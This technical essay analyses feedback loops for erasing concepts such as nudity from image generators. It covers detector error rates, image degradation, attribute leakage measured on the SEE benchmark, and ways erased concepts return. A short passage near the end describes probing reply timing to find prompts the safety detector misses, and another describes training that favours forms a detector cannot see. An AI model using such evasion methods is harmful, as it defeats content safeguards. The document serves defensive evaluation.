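- It also flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless images.
- The loop therefore runs 392 second passes, and only 24% of them are justified.

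If a second pass removes the target 90% of the time, 9 or 10 of the 95 detected images still show it. Including the 5 that were missed, the service delivers about 15 images with the target instead of 100. The loop also redraws three or four images that needed no change for every one it corrects.

The share of second passes that are justified is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

where p is how often the target appears, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For the invented road prompt, where 60% of pictures contain trees, the same detector would be right in 98% of cases. Needless corrections are therefore mainly a problem for rare targets, and nudity in response to ordinary prompts is presumably one of them.

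A stricter detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose it lowers the detection rate from 95% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.5%. The loop then redraws about 50 harmless images instead of 297, but about 28 delivered images show the target instead of 15. The better setting depends on the target, because a provider would probably accept many spoiled pictures to block one illegal image, but not to block one image of a tree.

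False alarms also become more common as the number of targets grows. If the detector checks for ten targets and makes independent errors at a rate of 3% for each, it flags 26% of harmless images. With 100 targets, it flags 95%. To keep the total at 5% for 100 targets, the rate for each would have to be about 0.05%. Real errors overlap, so the totals would be somewhat lower, but checking for as many targets as the 100 celebrities in the Semantic Surgery tests would still require a very low false-alarm rate for each.

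An average false-alarm rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of image. Suppose trucks make up 5% of a service's images, and the detector mistakes 40% of them for automobiles but only 1% of other images. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 3%. Most users would never notice a problem, but those who wanted pictures of trucks would have 40% of them redrawn. Providers therefore need to measure false alarms separately for the things that most resemble each target.

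### When the correction is too strong

Even a justified correction can spoil a picture, because subtracting a concept can produce an embedding unlike any that the text encoder makes. One sign of this is its length. If a is the cosine between the prompt's embedding e and the target's direction D, then

‖e − sD‖² = ‖e‖² − 2sa‖e‖‖D‖ + s²‖D‖²

For the invented prompt "a road", the cosine a was −0.20 and the strength s was 0.83. If D is 0.7 times as long as e, the corrected embedding is 25% longer than the original. The length would stay the same only if a were about 0.29. All the thresholds in the Semantic Surgery paper are below zero, so a is negative whenever the text check finds nothing and the loop acts alone. In those cases, the correction lengthens the embedding.

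CLIP's text encoder ends with a normalisation step that keeps its vectors at similar lengths, so the denoiser has had little or no training on longer ones. Cross-attention multiplies these vectors by fixed matrices to get its keys and values, so longer vectors tend to concentrate the attention and enlarge its output, and guidance then exaggerates the effect. This could cause harsh contrast, lost texture and muddled shapes, though nobody seems to have measured how these defects depend on the length of a corrected embedding.

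Xiong and colleagues' test of Semantic Surgery against UnlearnDiffAtk gives some indirect evidence that feedback can damage images. The attack never brought the concept back, but the images were often badly degraded. The attack prompts had high presence scores, so the method subtracted almost all of D from them. The prompts' strange wording could also have caused some of the damage.

Another kind of damage occurs because the correction specifies what to remove but not what to draw in its place. This is how the prompt "dog and cat playing together" produced a picture of children. The picture is coherent, but it isn't what the user asked for, and a detector that checks only for dogs and cats will pass it. Chen and colleagues, who developed Bi-Erasing, describe a worse outcome they call "content voids", which are hollow, washed-out or incoherent regions where the model had nothing suitable to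 draw.

They also measured how erasure strength affects image quality by using ESD to erase nudity at different values of η, which sets that strength. Higher values left less nudity, but FID rose sharply once η passed 1.0. Gandikota and colleagues had also found that ESD damaged images of ordinary objects much more at η = 10 than at η = 1.

This is probably because guidance multiplies ESD's reversed difference by w. At η = 1 the resulting push is as large as in ordinary use, but at η = 2 it is twice as large, and the denoiser then has to continue from images unlike those it was trained on.

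This tipping point doesn't carry over to Semantic Surgery, where a strength of 1.0 means subtracting one full text direction and has no fixed relation to η = 1 in ESD. The paper has no results for stronger corrections, so a developer who raised the limit to remove concepts that are hard to erase would have to test where image quality collapses.

Steering with sparse-autoencoder features can also cause artefacts, as Xiahou and colleagues warn about SAeUron.

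Limiting the strength protects image quality, but leaves more of the target in place. Changing the direction of the correction involves the same trade-off, as Upman and colleagues found with CARE. Instead of subtracting along the target's direction t, CARE uses

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the rows of B are the vectors of M concepts worth keeping. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that these concepts share, and a smaller γ protects them more. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE changed pictures of SpongeBob less than AdaVD did, with an FID of 7.5 instead of 9.3. But the CLIP score for Mickey, which was 26.6 before erasure, fell only to 22.6 with CARE, compared with 19.9 with AdaVD. By this measure, sparing the other characters gave up about 40% of the effect on Mickey. Snoopy lost nothing and was erased slightly better, so the cost can fall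 entirely on one of several targets.

### Descriptions that move to other objects

A correction can remove an object but leave its attributes, such as color, in the image. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "An image of a blue couch and a potted plant". After "couch" was erased, the model produced an image with two blue potted plants and no couch.

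They built the SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) benchmark to measure such effects. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles, food and furniture. Each prompt names one object, either alone or with any combination of a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red wooden car". With three options for each attribute, there are 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Each model produced four images per prompt, or 20,224 images, and the edited and unedited models used the same seeds.

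The study tested UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against prompts designed to revive the concept. It used CLIP to classify the images and asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The table gives the CLIP results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An ideal method would have low values in the first and last columns and high values in the middle one.

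| Model | Erased object, with or without attributes | Other objects | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The figures from the three vision-language models were usually within about three percentage points of CLIP's. Four of the methods showed the same pattern when tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

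Erased objects returned more often when the prompt added attributes. Models that no longer drew a bird for "a bird" still drew one for "a red bird", and the rate rose as the wording moved further from the object's plain name. Erasing a whole group mostly failed. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven groups, every method left the group recognisable in more than 80% of images.

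Erasure did the most damage to other objects when they resembled the target. Erasing "cup" lowered the recognition rate for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%, and erasing "blue couch" prevented the models from drawing a blue chair. These losses are much larger than in the CIFAR-10 test, where UCE drew other objects almost as reliably as the unedited model. The long strings of attributes may explain part of the difference, since an edited model could lose "small green rubber cup" before it loses "cup".

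For the last column, the prompts paired an erased object that had an attribute with another object that had none. The unedited model already gave the attribute to the wrong object 35% of the time, and erasure raised this by 17 to 26 percentage points. The rates for each kind of attribute, from four of the methods, show what moved most:

| Attribute | Unedited model | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
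| Size | 55.3% | 66.5–76.0% |
| Colour | 20.4% | 45.5–50.1% |
| Material | 30.2% | 39.8–60.3% |

Saha and colleagues conclude that size moves most, because its rates after erasure are the highest. But the rate for colour rose by 25 to 30 points, and the rate for size by only 11 to 21. Size is also hard to judge, because once the couch is gone, a donut may fill more of the frame and look "large" even if the word "large" had no effect on it. A blue potted plant is clearer evidence that the attribute itself moved.

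The attention maps show that the word "wooden" in "a wooden bench and a bird" acted on the bench in the unedited model. After the erasure it acted on the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. The order of the words probably contributes, because in CLIP's encoder the vector for "wooden" contains nothing about the later word "bench". An edit aimed at "bench" therefore leaves "wooden" nearly intact, and the bird is the only object left for "wooden" to describe.

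A second pass would likely have the same side effect, because Semantic Surgery's correction would remove "couch" from the embedding but little of "blue". This is an inference, since none of the six methods uses a feedback loop. The loop would also miss this side effect, because its detector checks only for couches. A provider could use a vision-language model to check whether the delivered picture matches the rest of the prompt, as SEE does. This would require another model run for each image, and some of the answers would be wrong.

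Saha and colleagues also compared two ways of erasing all 63 attribute variants of an object. Erasing them one after another removed the object more thoroughly than erasing them all in a single edit. This favours repeated correction, but the comparison measures only how well the target disappears, and 63 successive edits might also do more harm to other objects.

### Ways for the concept to return

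Feedback also creates new ways for the concept to come back. Published measurements cover only parts of these ways, and none seems to come from a complete feedback loop.

The concept can return if the feedback loop edits the first image instead of starting again. Semantic Surgery's second pass starts from noise, but a developer might prefer to keep the road where it was and change only the roadside. Image editors often do this by adding noise to the finished picture and denoising it with new text. At noise level 400 of 1,000, the original picture, including the shapes of the trees, still accounts for about 43% of the noisy latent image. Lu and colleagues measured how readily erased models complete a concept from this kind of visual context, and it is fairly safe to infer that a feedback loop would do the same. Starting from level 800 would reduce the original picture's share to about 4%,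 but it would also lose most of the layout that the developer wanted to keep. A full restart would lose all of it.

Training against a single detector also lets an erased concept return, because it makes the forms that the detector misses more common. Suppose that 54% of a model's road pictures contain trees that the detector finds, 6% contain trees that it misses, and 40% contain none. Suppose also that training eliminates every picture that the detector flags and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The missed trees then appear in 6 of every 46 pictures, or 13%, which is more than twice their old share. The total share of pictures with trees has fallen from 60% to 13%, although the detector detects none.

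Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because the detector scores a picture with unrecognised trees as highly as one without trees. If the rest of the reward favours a leafy roadside, training will increase silhouettes, reflections or whatever else the detector misses. This is an inference from how the reward works, and published tests of erasure don't measure it. The remedy is to evaluate the model with a second detector that wasn't used in training, and to have people check a sample of the pictures in which neither detector finds the target. A second detector that recognises the target well may be hard to find if the target is unusual, and human checks are slow and sometimes distressing.

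The loop also has to create the forbidden image before it can detect it. In the object tests of Semantic Surgery, 72 of about 1,500 first images contained the erased object. This is harmless for a tree, but creating or keeping some kinds of image may be illegal. A copy could survive in a cache, an error log or a queue for human review, and later end up in a training set. If the training set pairs the image with its original prompt, "a road", the model will learn the association that the loop was correcting.

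A provider can hold the first image in memory and delete it after the check, recording only the prompt and the scores. But nobody can then review the deleted images to find false alarms, and the provider loses examples that could improve the detector. Correction during generation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Concept Corrector also decodes an estimate of the picture to check it.

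The time a picture takes can also reveal whether the detector found something. Semantic Surgery takes twice as long when it runs two passes instead of one, so a slow reply suggests a detection. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture could therefore search for wordings that produce it quickly, which would suggest that the detector had missed it. This attack is an inference, and a busy server would make the times less clear. Making every reply take as long as two passes would hide the difference but slow down replies that need only one. Xiong and colleagues also suggest logging prompts with high presence scores, because their attack prompts consistently scored high. Such a log would miss low-scoring prompts like "a road".

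Finally, errors can accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on generated images. Suppose each round reproduces the defects in its training pictures and adds a defect to 2% of the pictures without one. After ten rounds, about 18% of the pictures have a defect. If real photographs without defects make up half of every training set, the share of generated pictures with defects levels off at about 4%. This requires a steady supply of suitable photographs that don't contain the target concept.

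Detector errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose a provider uses the detector that mistakes 40% of trucks for automobiles, and removes every picture it flags before each round of training. If the model reproduces the proportions in its training set, trucks fall from 5% of its pictures to 0.4% in five rounds, although nobody asked to erase them.

These figures are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of such losses over repeated rounds of concept erasure. The risk doesn't apply to every method that trains on generated images. TICoE uses one fixed set of pictures, so defects can't build up from round to round, and FlowErase-RL learns from the scores its pictures receive instead of copying the pictures. The repeated filtering and copying in the example is closer to what a provider might do when it retrains a model on its own output.

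### What the safeguards would cost

The table shows what extra checks would achieve for the invented service with 10,000 images. Its figures are based on the assumptions that any second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, that a second pass again succeeds 90% of the time, and that an unnecessary second pass never introduces the target.

| Procedure | Second passes | Needless second passes | Delivered images with the target | Refused requests |
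|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Loop with one detector | 392 | 297 | 15 | 0 |
| Same loop, refusing if flagged again | 392 | 297 | 5 | 20 |
| Loop if both detectors agree | 99 | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| Loop if either detector reports the target | 685 | 585 | 10 | 0 |
| Loop if either reports it, refusing if either flags it again | 685 | 585 | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

Checking the corrected image and refusing when it fails removes two-thirds of the remaining targets. For every 10,000 requests, this adds 392 detector runs and about 20 refusals. More than half of those refusals would be mistakes, because most corrected images are harmless and the detector still flags 3% of the harmless ones. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile when the erased concept is nudity, but when it is trees, a user would surely prefer a picture of a road with a tree beside it to no picture.

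A second detector can reduce either needless second passes or misses, depending on how the system uses it. If the system corrects an image only when both detectors find the target, it runs almost no needless second passes but leaves slightly more targets than it would with one detector. If it corrects an image when either detector finds the target, it runs almost twice as many needless second passes, but in this example it leaves 10 targets instead of 15. Nearly all of those 10 come from failed corrections, which the system can catch only by checking images again after correcting them.

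A second detector helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Models trained on similar pictures may overlook the same small or unusual examples. If the second detector also misses half of the targets the first one misses, the last procedure in the table delivers about 3 images with the target instead of fewer than 1. The four models in the SEE study agreed closely on average, but this doesn't show whether their errors are independent, because averages can match whether or not two models fail on the same images. To find out, a provider would have to label a sample by hand and count how often both detectors miss the same target.
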